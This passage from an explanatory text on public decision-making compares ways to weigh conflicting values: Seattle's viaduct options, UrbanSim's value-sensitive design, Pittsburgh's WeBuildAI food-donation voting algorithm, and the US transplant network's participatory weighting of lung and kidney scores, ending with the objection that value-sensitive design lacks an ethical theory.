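In a cost–benefit analysis, analysts convert everything into money. Suppose the road carries 100,000 trips on each of 250 days a year for 30 years, and the analysts price an hour of travel at $20. An extra minute on each trip then costs $250 million in total, and six minutes cost $1.5 billion. The analysts must also price each point on the waterfront rating. The elevated road has the largest net benefit if a point is worth less than $100 million, surface streets if it is worth between $100 million and $625 million, and the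 tunnel if it is worth more than that.

Every option can therefore come out best, depending on a price that nobody observes. Economists often ask people what they would pay for a benefit such as a quiet waterfront. But people tend to demand much more money to give up a piece of nature than they would pay to gain it, so the answer depends on which question the economist asks. Discounting future delays at 7 per cent a year would also cut the cost of the six minutes from $1.5 billion to about $620 million.

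Planners who use direct trade-offs ask how much of one value would make up for a loss of another, so they don't need to price everything in money. Compared with the elevated road, surface streets add six minutes of delay and five rating points, so they are the better option if a point is worth more than 1.2 minutes, even without counting the $1 billion saved. This assumes there is an exchange rate between minutes and points, and that rate may not be constant. A sixth minute of delay could matter more than the first if it makes people miss a connection.

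Some people also refuse to make certain trades. Most of us would think less of someone who named a price for betraying a friend, and residents might feel the same about accepting money to keep a road that could collapse in an earthquake. Van de Poel suggests that such refusals may reflect a moral obligation to provide at least a minimum of the value in question. Trading may be acceptable above that minimum, but no gain elsewhere is enough to justify falling below it.

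Maximin here means choosing the option whose worst-scoring value is least bad, whereas in the rules for distributing wellbeing it means favouring the worst-off people. The tunnel scores worst on cost, the elevated road on the waterfront, and surface streets on travel time. If councillors think a six-minute delay is less bad than a $4 billion bill or an ugly waterfront, they choose surface streets. The person who loses most could be a low-paid worker with a long drive, so protecting the weakest value may not help the worst-off person.

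Councillors don't need exact figures for this method, but they must judge whether a bad score for cost is worse than a bad score for travel, which is hard. Maximin can also lead to strange decisions. If engineers found a way to halve the cost of surface streets and add a park, but each trip took ten seconds longer, the city would have to reject the new plan because travel time, already the worst score, would be slightly worse.

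Satisficing means setting a minimum acceptable level for each value. It requires no common scale, but the result depends on the levels chosen. If Seattle allowed no more than five extra minutes and $3 billion, and required a waterfront rating of at least 5, all three options would fail. If it allowed seven minutes, only surface streets would pass. If it also raised its budget to $4.5 billion, the tunnel would pass too, and the city would need another method to choose between them. The levels are less arbitrary when they come from law or a clear moral duty, such as an earthquake safety standard.

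The Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC) in the San Francisco Bay Area uses thresholds to test transport projects. It asks whether a project's benefits exceed its costs, whether lower-income households get more than 60 per cent of the improvement in access, and whether the project conflicts with the region's guiding principles. MTC (2020) applied the first two tests under three possible futures. In a later round, MTC's *Transit 2050+/Plan Bay Area 2050+* (2024) lists one project whose benefits were several times its costs in every future but which did badly on equity in all of them. Another project's benefits were less than half its costs in every future, but it advanced equity in two. The scores show the conflict, but commissioners still have to decide which project deserves funding.

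Van de Poel uses "judgment" to mean rethinking what each value requires. In his example, refrigerator manufacturers first took safety to mean that the coolant must not burn, which ruled out some coolants that do less harm to the climate. They later took it to mean that the whole refrigerator must have a low risk of exploding, which they found they could achieve with flammable coolants. Seattle could similarly decide that what matters is whether people can get to work on time, rather than how fast they can drive through the city centre. Better buses might then meet that requirement as well as a highway would. The danger is that officials will weaken a value until their favourite plan satisfies it.

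The last method is to invent a better option. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary, with a dam. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because the dam would stop the tides. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened. It eased the conflict between safety and ecology, although it wasn't the best option for either. A bored tunnel similarly eases the conflict between traffic and the waterfront, but its cost creates a new conflict.

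Van de Poel recommends combining the methods when moral values conflict. Designers should first reject options that break a clear moral obligation, then try to invent better ones, and finally choose among those that remain, usually by direct trade-offs. Seattle could quickly reject an unsafe viaduct this way, but it would still need an exchange rate between minutes, money and the waterfront to choose a replacement.

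### A simulation without a single score

The designers of UrbanSim, a computer simulation for city planning, decided not to set an exchange rate between values. Paul Waddell and others at the University of Washington developed the program to project the effects of transport and land-use plans over 20 to 30 years. Alan Borning, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn brought value-sensitive design to the project, making it an early use of the method in public administration. According to Borning, regional planning agencies in Detroit, Houston, Seattle and Salt Lake City were using UrbanSim by 2009.

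The program simulates one year at a time. Each year, some households decide to move and new ones arrive. The program uses patterns in data from the region to calculate how likely each household is to choose each available home, then picks a home at random according to those probabilities. Other parts of the program simulate employers, property prices and construction, and a separate model estimates traffic. Planners can run the simulation with and without a new railway, for example, and compare the results.

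To test the program, the team started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and ran it to 1994. Friedman gives a correlation of 0.917 between projected and actual job density, allowing for errors of one 150-metre grid cell. Most employers probably stayed where they were, which would make a high correlation easier to reach. A planner would need to know how well the program predicts the places that change.

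Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell (2011), in *Uncertain benefits*, used UrbanSim with a traffic model to study the removal of Seattle's viaduct. This was a statistical study, not a VSD project. They simulated demolition in 2010 without a replacement and looked at morning commutes in 2020. On the eight routes that used the viaduct, journeys took 1.5 to 9.2 minutes longer, with an average increase of 6 minutes. Some trips on the nearby Interstate 5 were slower at first but had recovered by 2020, as people had time to move or change jobs and businesses had time to relocate.

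For every viaduct route, the 95 per cent range included no change in travel time, and for a few it included a delay of more than 20 minutes. A council with a seven-minute limit on delays therefore could not tell whether surface streets would meet it. Adrian Raftery, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that whether six minutes is worth avoiding "comes down to a value judgment", and the team took no position.

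### Keeping description apart from advocacy

In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn committed themselves to building three values into UrbanSim: fairness (meaning freedom from bias), accountability and democracy. They treated other values, such as affordable housing, property rights, short commutes and open space, as belonging to the stakeholders, and the program was not to favour any of these in advance.

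Choosing a coarse map early on could have biased UrbanSim towards cars, because a coarse map is good enough for modelling drivers but not pedestrians. People who wanted walkable neighbourhoods would then have had no results to cite. The team decided that fairness required a finer map, even though it made the simulation harder to build.

UrbanSim reports its results as separate indicators, which are not added together. Each measures one feature of the simulated region in a given year, such as population density, greenhouse gas emissions, or the share of trips people make by public transport. In *Informing public deliberation*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who links the legitimacy of a decision to discussion in which people try to understand rather than manipulate each other. They wanted people on opposing sides to be able to argue about a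 plan without first arguing about whether the software was rigged.

UrbanSim's designers separated description from advocacy, much as a newspaper prints news and opinion on different pages. *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, by Friedman, Borning and colleagues, describes technical pages that define each indicator, explain how to interpret it and show the code that calculates it. On other pages, outside organisations explain which indicators they think matter most and what they would consider a good result. The designers claimed that the distinction between describing and advocating was useful, not that the technical pages were perfectly neutral.

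Three organisations with different politics took part. Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group, opposed sprawl and highlighted population density and the share of people living in compact neighbourhoods. The Washington Association of Realtors, which represents estate agents, wanted enough land for new homes and highlighted buildable vacant land. The King County Benchmark Program, a government office, listed land-use indicators with the outcomes that official policy aimed for. The researchers wrote the first drafts for all three from material the organisations had published, and the organisations then edited them or asked for changes.

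By taking part, these organisations went from indirect to direct stakeholders. They could also ask for new indicators. The team set priorities based on gaps in its coverage, requests from partners and practical matters such as the available data. It didn't want to decide by majority vote, because an issue like wheelchair access affects few people but is morally important.

| Category | Indicators before | Added | Total |
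|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Households and population | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Land use and property development | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Transport | 0 | 8 | 8 |

All four environmental indicators came from this process. Before it, someone comparing two plans in UrbanSim could have studied their effects on land in great detail but found nothing about emissions. The gap existed because the program was poorly connected to the traffic model, but it would still have biased the comparison.

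### What 20 citizens thought of it

Friedman and colleagues tested the pages on 10 women and 10 men from four Seattle neighbourhoods. Each took part in a 90-minute interview, tried out the pages and judged the parts separately and together. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement. "All views" means the whole section for organisations' perspectives, which could hold any number of them.

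| Statement | Environmental group | County | Realtors | All views | Technical pages | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is coherent | 95 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 90 | 85 |
| It is informative | 80 | 80 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| It helps support diverse opinions | 37 | 68 | 56 | 83 | 85 | 100 |
| It is useful for advocating certain views | 89 | 70 | 95 | 94 | 71 | 89 |
| It supports the democratic process | 68 | 90 | 67 | 89 | 70 | 89 |
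| It would be all right as the only information | 15 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 55 |
| It would not unfairly discriminate if it were the only information | 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 55 |

People clearly preferred the whole system to any one part. Everyone who gave an opinion thought the system supported diverse views, and 89 per cent thought it supported democracy. But only 55 per cent said it would be acceptable as the only source of information, and the same share said it would not discriminate unfairly. The researchers counted people who were unsure on the last two questions as not approving.

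The statistical comparison makes the whole system look somewhat better than it was. Friedman and colleagues compared the 55 per cent who accepted the whole system on its own with the 5 per cent who accepted both the section of views and the technical pages, and two approvals are harder to get than one. Among the single parts, the county's pages were the most acceptable, and 30 per cent accepted them. With only 20 people, percentages between about 30 and 70 are also consistent with an even split in the wider public.

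Seventy-one per cent of participants thought the technical pages useful for advocacy, although the researchers had expected people to see them as separate from politics. One participant explained that "you have to have facts to advocate for a viewpoint". Another recalled a transport expert who used to bring results from his own model to public meetings, where everyone else was at a disadvantage because they could not run or check it. Publishing the code and definitions helps, but a neighbourhood group without a programmer may still be unable to use them.

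The county's pages favoured much the same direction as the environmental group's, but presented it as adopted public policy. Ninety per cent thought the county's pages supported the democratic process, compared with 68 per cent for the environmental group's. The difference could easily be due to chance in a group this small, though people may give more credit to goals that an elected government has approved.

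Half of the participants had postgraduate degrees. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they need to hear from a wider range of residents, including young, elderly and disadvantaged people. The study took place before the system was ready for use in public decisions, so it shows whether people found the information fair, not whether the information led to a better plan. None of the example indicators measures wellbeing directly.

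### Who chooses instead?

Critics can object that designers who refuse to optimise only leave the choice to someone else. Whether or not a council builds the tunnel, its decision puts some value on the minutes, the money and the waterfront, even if nobody writes that value down. Opponents can at least attack an explicit formula. With 54 indicators, a politician can choose a plan for private reasons and then find three indicators that support it. One of the study's participants expected both developers and neighbours to "fact pick" in this way.

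A planning agency may also add the missing objective later. Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area UrbanSim (BAUS)* describes the region's own version of the program, which simulates where households and firms will go and passes the results to a traffic model. Planners used it for Plan Bay Area 2050+, which is a conventional regional plan, not a VSD project. Lion (2025), a critic of the plan, quotes its modelling report as saying that planners tested housing strategies "to find a package" that would allow enough new homes by 2050. Lion argues that they set a housing target and then adjusted their assumptions to justify it.

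The quotation supports only part of this charge. Searching for policies that would meet a target is a normal use of a simulation, and it is different from changing the assumptions about how people behave. But the target is still a constraint that came from outside the software, so objectives can enter the planning process even if UrbanSim contains none.

UrbanSim's designers can reply that this is right, because elected bodies should choose the objectives. The governing boards of two regional bodies adopted the Bay Area plan in March 2026, and ABAG's *Plan Bay Area 2050+* states that cities and counties keep all their authority over local land use. Chang's idea of parity supports the designers' reply. If two plans are on a par, further analysis will not show that one is better, and a community has to commit to being one kind of place or another. The people who will live with the result have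 the best claim to make that commitment, through the councillors they elect.

Elections do not solve the underlying problem, though, since Arrow's theorem is itself about voting. Suppose three councillors rank Seattle's options by travel time, the waterfront and cost respectively. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Children and future residents, who will use the road for decades, have no vote. Officials also may not wait for the evidence. Seattle's officials had settled on a tunnel in early 2009, before the public could read how uncertain the benefit to commuters was.

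Borning and colleagues accept that they rely on a legitimate political process and that UrbanSim "would not repair a fundamentally flawed context of use". Their reply is a good one for a decision like the viaduct, provided the process works reasonably well. A city replaces a highway once in several decades, and councillors have time to compare the plans and explain their choice. Scoring systems for supported housing or donor livers have to produce a ranking every time a place or an organ becomes available. Councillors can't debate each case, so they can keep control of the choice only by approving a rule in advance. That rule has to include the exchange rates that UrbanSim's designers were able to leave out.

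## Letting the people affected set the weights

A council that approves a scoring rule in advance has to decide how much weight each of its goals gets relative to the others. Officials and statisticians usually choose these weights, but a council could instead question the people the rule will affect and calculate the weights from their answers. A food charity in Pittsburgh and the US organ transplant network have both tried this. Neither used value-sensitive design, but both projects resemble the empirical investigations that VSD teams carry out.

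### Donated food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit, passes on surplus food from shops, schools and caterers. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and tended to pick recipients she had used recently. Twenty per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations.

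In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a food charity that wanted software to share food more fairly, but whose staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours neighbourhoods that need it less. The researchers let staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors decide the balance.

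Their method combines voting theory with participatory design, in which the users of a technology share control over it. Lee and colleagues contrast it with Value Sensitive Algorithm Design, a five-step process that other researchers had proposed and applied to Wikipedia's bots. In that process, designers interpret what stakeholders tell them and then make the trade-offs themselves. WeBuildAI calculates the trade-offs from participants' answers, so designers' own preferences have less influence.

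The researchers recruited 23 participants, mostly through the charity's email list: all three staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together counted as one volunteer. All but one of the participants were white. Fifteen completed every session over the course of a year.

None of the clients who ate the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely know how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. In VSD's terms the clients are indirect stakeholders. Their interests counted, because the software took account of poverty in their neighbourhoods, but they had no say in setting the weights.

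### A model of each person's judgments

Participants first spent an hour choosing between pairs of invented recipients. Each of the 40 to 50 questions described two organisations by factors such as travel time, local poverty, number of clients and weeks since the last donation. Software then looked for the weights that best fitted each person's choices.

Suppose the software learns that one volunteer's score for a recipient is

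−3 × travel time + 2 × poverty rate,

with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an hour's drive or a poverty rate of 60 per cent. A pantry 15 minutes away in an area with 12 per cent poverty scores −0.75 + 0.4 = −0.35. One that is 30 minutes away in an area with 48 per cent poverty scores −1.5 + 1.6 = 0.1, so the model chooses the second. It also assumes that judgments vary at random, so it expects the volunteer to be less consistent when two scores are close.

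In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by hand. They later compared the two models without knowing which was which, and ten of the 15 preferred the learned one. For the participants whose models the researchers could test on 50 new questions, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of a person's answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. For one volunteer, however, the learned model predicted only 56 per cent of her answers, while her handwritten rule predicted 80 per cent.

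### How the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, the same points system as in the Seattle road example. With three recipients, first place earns two points and second place earns one.

All but one of the participants who discussed voting power thought it should differ between groups. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each member of staff had about 15 votes out of 100 and each person from a recipient organisation had three.

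Here is an invented vote on one donation, in which everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Church | Shelter | School |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | School | Shelter | Church |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | School | Church |
| Donors | 11 | School | Church | Shelter |

The shelter gets 46 + 24 + (2 × 19) = 108 points, the church (2 × 46) + 11 = 103, and the school (2 × 24) + 19 + (2 × 11) = 89. The shelter therefore wins as a compromise, though it gets only 19 first-choice votes. The school would win if all four groups had equal votes, and the church would win if only first choices counted.

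If the shelter turns the food down, the church is next on the list. But rerunning the models' vote with only the remaining two would put the school ahead of the church by 54 votes to 46. This is one of the difficulties behind Arrow's theorem. The charity would have to decide whether dispatchers should go down the list or rerun the vote.

The dispatcher makes the final decision. The software shows her the top twelve recipients, with each one's total score and its average rank in each group.

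### What changed in the simulation

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already placed in 2018.

| Result | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate around the recipient | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median local household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
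| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |

The algorithm sent food to poorer areas and shortened the trips. This result is encouraging, but it is better evidence about the dispatchers' habits than about the participants' weights. Dispatchers were choosing from memory under pressure, and a formula written quickly by one analyst might also have beaten them. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or could not handle the type of food, but it could not show whether the others would have accepted the food.

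Every participant thought including several groups made the algorithm fairer. The exercise also corrected some of the staff's assumptions. One staff member had believed volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that several gave as much weight to recipients' needs. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large organisations.

One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards because its staff had given little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she thought most important. She still considered the algorithm fair, since everyone had contributed to it. The participants' opinions are weak evidence of how an outsider would see the result, because they had all taken part and got to know the researchers.

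Lee and colleagues planned to put the algorithm into use. The charity has since developed a platform called Food Rescue Hero, which other food charities also use. Ridge, its director of partner success, says the software suggests recipients based on several factors, including how long ago each last received a donation, and leaves the decision to people. She does not mention voting by stakeholders' models, so it is unclear whether the current system still uses the participants' weights.

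According to Ridge, the sites that had received the fewest deliveries now get twice as many as they did before the suggestions began. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because sites with unusually few deliveries in one period often get more in the next.

### Turning comparisons into weights

The US transplant network used a different technique, the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. Participants compare two attributes at a time, rather than two people or organisations. They rate how much more important one attribute is than the other on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

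Suppose a nurse says that urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant and four times as important as a short journey for the organ. She also says that survival is three times as important as a short journey. Each answer goes in one row of the table and its inverse in another. The weight for each criterion is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots.

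| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts twice as much as survival and four times as much as a short journey, survival should count twice as much as a short journey, but she said three times. The calculation finds a compromise between her three answers.

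It also treats her answers as exact ratios, which is a stronger assumption. The form used in the US labelled 5 as "strong" and 9 as "extreme". With two attributes, a rating of "extreme" produces weights of 90 and 10 per cent, even if the person meant only that the choice was obvious.

### Lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, used to sort patients into classes with hard boundaries. For example, a patient just outside a circle around the donor's hospital could rank below a patient just inside it. In 2023 the network replaced this system for lungs with a composite score, which is the weighted sum of a patient's ratings on several attributes.

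*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) describes an online exercise that the network ran in 2020 to help set the weights. Of the 196 people who took part, 44 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent were patients or recipients' relatives. Those who finished in one sitting took an average of eight minutes. The network's lung committee did the same exercise. The table shows the participants' weights, the committee's weights and the weights in the actual score, all in per cent. The participants' weights count each of their six groups equally.

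| Attribute | Committee | Participants | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 27 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 10 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biologically hard to match | 19 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ | 9 | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of placement, mainly distance | 9 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

(Alcorn's comparison prints 10 for the committee's weight on hard-to-match patients, but the committee's reported split of 54 per cent for equity and 46 for utility requires 19.)

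The 2023 score matched the participants' weights closely on distance and fairly closely on children. But it gave past donors about half the weight that either group wanted, and gave survival after a transplant more weight than either group did. The network had never promised to adopt the participants' answers. It compared them with the committee's views, the law and an analysis of the old policy, then chose which weights to simulate.

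The averages don't show some sharp disagreements between groups. Professionals from the organisations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When participants weighed only urgency against survival, the general public gave survival 64 per cent of the weight, nearly the reverse of the old policy, which gave urgency two-thirds.

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review article, reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score. These results reflect the change of system as a whole, so they can't show that the participants improved the weights.

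### Kidneys

In early 2022, 431 people completed a similar exercise for kidneys. According to *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022), 65 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and only 10 per cent were patients. Participants ranked medical urgency first and ease of placement last.

Temple (2025) explains in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* that the kidney committee used these answers to set its first weights. The committee then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find weights that would produce the outcomes it wanted, such as equal access for patients who are hard to match and shorter journeys for kidneys. In September 2023 the network's board added further goals, including fewer unused kidneys. Weimer (2025) concludes in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design* that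 the weights became settings in machine-learning optimisation more than statements of values.

This approach makes sense because people care about who lives and who waits, and have no direct interest in whether a weight is 15 or 20. But if weights are only settings, the committee asked participants about the wrong thing. It could have shown them the simulated results of several policies and asked which they preferred. Like the people consulted on San Francisco's school zones, patients may not know what they want until they see concrete options.

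### The board changes the lung score

On 20 November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight on ease of placement for lungs from 10 to 15 per cent and to reduce the other weights in proportion. It used an emergency procedure, and the change took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the board acted because organs were increasingly going to patients out of the ranked order, a rise that had coincided with the introduction of the 2023 score. The board hoped that shorter distances would make the list easier to follow.

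The headline weight rose by half, but the board also changed how points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.7 points fewer than one 100 miles away. The new formula widens this gap to 9.45 points. Suppose two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and that without a transplant the sicker one can expect to live for three months of the coming year and the other for six.

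| Patient | Urgency + distance, old score | Urgency + distance, new score |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patient, 1,000 miles away | 10.6 + 7.2 = 17.8 | 10.0 + 3.8 = 13.8 |
| Less sick patient, 100 miles away | 4.2 + 8.8 = 13.0 | 3.9 + 13.2 = 17.1 |

After the change, the lungs would go to the nearer patient instead of the sicker one. Someone who read only that a weight had risen by five points would probably not expect this.

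The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, objected that the board had overridden the unanimous advice of its own lung committee, and argued that the out-of-order problem had largely resolved itself. Opponents who wrote to the network complained that it had not consulted the public beforehand, and several feared worse access in the western US. A study of 3,917 candidates, reported in RT Magazine, had found fewer suitable donor lungs available there than in parts of the Midwest and South.

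The board has a serious argument. If the people who place organs skip the list, the weights no longer determine who gets a lung, however carefully participants chose them. But OPTN itself expects the change only to reduce the problem. Participants had ranked ease of placement last, so the board needed stronger evidence than a correlation before overriding them without consultation.

Public comments closed on 3 July 2026, and the Lung Transplant Foundation says the board will review them before voting on whether to make the change permanent. Otherwise the change expires in May 2027. The kidney score has stalled as well. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports in *A Year in Review* that it told the network to pause related work on composite scores until it had dealt with out-of-order allocation.

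### Who answers, and how they are counted

None of these exercises surveyed a representative group. The Pittsburgh participants had time, internet access and an existing connection to the charity. The transplant exercises attracted far more professionals than patients, and such surveys mostly miss patients who are too ill to answer.

The network tried to correct for this by also reporting averages in which each of the six groups counted equally. This creates a different distortion, because the general public made up only 1 per cent of the kidney participants, or roughly four people, yet carried as much weight as about 280 hospital professionals. Larkin and Alcorn both warn that the results are not a public opinion survey. If so, it is unclear what the percentages measure, and the written comments may be more useful than the averages.

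In Pittsburgh, the participants chose how much voting power each group had. That is more open than leaving the choice to the researchers, but it meant they were deciding how much power people like them should have. The clients might well have asked for more than 24 per cent for the organisations that feed them, or for votes of their own.

A public body could help by recruiting the people who are missing from the process and paying them properly. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities and to include clients. VSD's rule of putting strongly affected people first would help a team decide whom to recruit, but it doesn't determine how many votes they should have.

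### The question shapes the answer

One member of the charity's staff gave much more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule than when she compared pairs of recipients. Comparing pairs reminded her of her daily work, so she thought about travel time. She eventually chose the model the software had learned from her comparisons because she thought it was more realistic, though the rule she had written appealed to her ideals.

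A man from a recipient organisation made the opposite choice, preferring his own rule even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his new answers and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. His choice raises a difficulty for any method that judges a model by how well it predicts people's answers, because if someone thinks his quick answers were mistakes, a model that accurately reproduces them misrepresents his values.

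The transplant exercises differed in wording too. The lung form mostly compared abstract goals, while the kidney form compared types of patient, such as someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone who lived very near the donor's hospital. Most people will choose the patient who can no longer have dialysis, because that patient would otherwise die. A committee can learn from this which attribute should come first in an extreme case, but not how many points a slightly more urgent patient deserves over a slightly nearer one.

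The best reply is to ask people in more than one way and show them where their answers conflict, as Lee and colleagues did. This takes far longer than eight minutes, but it leaves the final judgment with the participants, which fits VSD's practice of returning to the same people as a design develops.

### What a weight will do

A weight has little meaning unless people know the range it applies to. Analysts estimating the weights implicit in the old lung policy put distance at 81 per cent when they compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. The figure was much lower with more realistic distances. A participant who says that distance should count for 10 per cent has probably not pictured a particular number of miles.

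Officials can deal with this by simulating the results and letting participants revise their weights, which neither transplant exercise did in its online form. The Pittsburgh participants saw how their models would rank recipients, but only for a few donations at a time, and a small preference for large organisations could add up to a great deal of food over a year.

Participants might also exaggerate how much a factor matters to them. Lee and colleagues think it would be virtually impossible for participants to gain from this, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems too confident, since a pantry in a very poor neighbourhood would gain on many donations if its representative overstated the importance of poverty. The stronger protection is that this representative has only three votes in 100.

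### Who chooses the attributes

Participants can weigh only the attributes that the organisers choose. The lung committee spent 2019 and much of 2020 choosing attributes before inviting the public to compare them. Quality of life was not among them, so nobody could give it any weight, although patients in the UK asked for it to be included in the liver score. The committee also chose the scales that convert miles or months into points, and the 2026 change shows how much those scales matter.

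The Pittsburgh researchers took their factors from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, which is a better way to start and close to what a VSD team would do. The people they interviewed cared how quickly a recipient could hand out food, but this was not among the final factors, which had to have reliable data. The researchers also left out the type of organisation because it might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice. Leaving it out is defensible, but the participants did not make that decision.

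Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that agencies can slip into "pseudo-participation". They also find limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. A body that asks people for weights should therefore publish what they said, which weights it adopted and the reasons for any difference. Unlike most agencies, the transplant network published enough for outsiders to make that comparison.

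### Choosing the objective itself

A more ambitious approach is to ask people about the objective as well as the weights. In the usual method, people report how much they value each item and a designer maximises the total. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024) that people may also care about how the items are shared. Their work is mathematical and did not use VSD or involve real participants.

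In their main example, each person's value is her own benefit, minus α times the average amount by which others are ahead of her, minus β times the average amount by which she is ahead of others. The more a person dislikes inequality, the higher her α and β. The designer then maximises the sum of these values.

Suppose a service has ten hours of home help a week to divide between Priya and Tom. Each hour would be worth 1.5 points to Priya or 1 point to Tom. Both have an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1.

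| Division of hours | Priya's benefit | Tom's benefit | Total benefit | Total value, counting dislike of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Priya | 15 | 0 | 15 | 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 |
| 4 to Priya, 6 to Tom | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The standard method gives Priya all the hours, while the participatory method divides them 4 to 6. Shirali and colleagues define its loss as the fall in total benefit, here 3 points, and its gain as the rise in total value, here 4.5. They also measure the most that any one person loses. Here that person is Priya, whose benefit is 2.5 times as large under the standard method.

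They prove that the loss, as a share of the total, grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people there are. In some cases, the gain can be any number of times larger than the loss. But the loss to a single person can grow with the number of participants, so a result that involves little loss overall may still be very bad for someone like Priya.

Tom has a reason to exaggerate. If his true α were 0.05, an honest answer would give Priya all the help, but claiming 0.4 gets him six hours. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get honest answers, and a service would need one before using the method to allocate anything people badly want.

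The designer also keeps much of the control. She supplies the list of possible objectives and decides that everyone's values should be added up. If Tom believes that the worst-off person should always come first, the method treats his belief as one preference among many, which others can outweigh if enough of them disagree. It also counts Priya's and Tom's feelings about each other's share, whether or not those feelings are fair, so it leaves open whether preferences can justify anything.

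## Can value-sensitive design choose a criterion without an ethical theory?

If Tom and enough of his neighbours believe that the worst-off person should come first, a designer can count their answers and build a system to match, but the count does not show that their view is right. Critics have long made a similar complaint about VSD, that designers can use it to find out what people value but it includes no ethical theory to help them decide which of those values a system should serve.

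### The missing-theory objection

Applied to the choice of an objective, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. VSD tells designers what stakeholders value.
2. The fact that people value something does not show that anyone ought to pursue it.
3. To choose between the sum criterion and a distributive criterion, a public body has to decide what it ought to pursue.
4. So a public body cannot make this choice using VSD alone.

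The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that VSD has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" (quoted in Jacobs and Huldtgren, *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, 2018). A team that treats what people value as proof of what they should value commits the naturalistic fallacy. Jacobs and Huldtgren think VSD's founders came close to this when they claimed that some values are universal. Even if every culture valued privacy, that would not settle how much privacy a city should give up to catch fraud.

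The council that had three ways to help Ruth, Omar and Joan could have the same problem. Option X produces the most wellbeing but does nothing for Ruth, who is the worst off, while option Z does the most for her. If the three residents vote in their own interests, X beats Z by two votes to one. The council would learn from the vote what they want, but not whether Omar's larger gain matters more than Ruth's smaller one. A more detailed survey wouldn't help, because if the council asked how strongly each resident felt and added up the answers, it would be using the sum criterion to decide whether to use that criterion.

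The first premise is the easiest to attack, because VSD teams analyse values as well as collecting them. The founders' list of values includes freedom from bias even if no stakeholder asks for it. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes a related approach that goes further, in which designers examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable.

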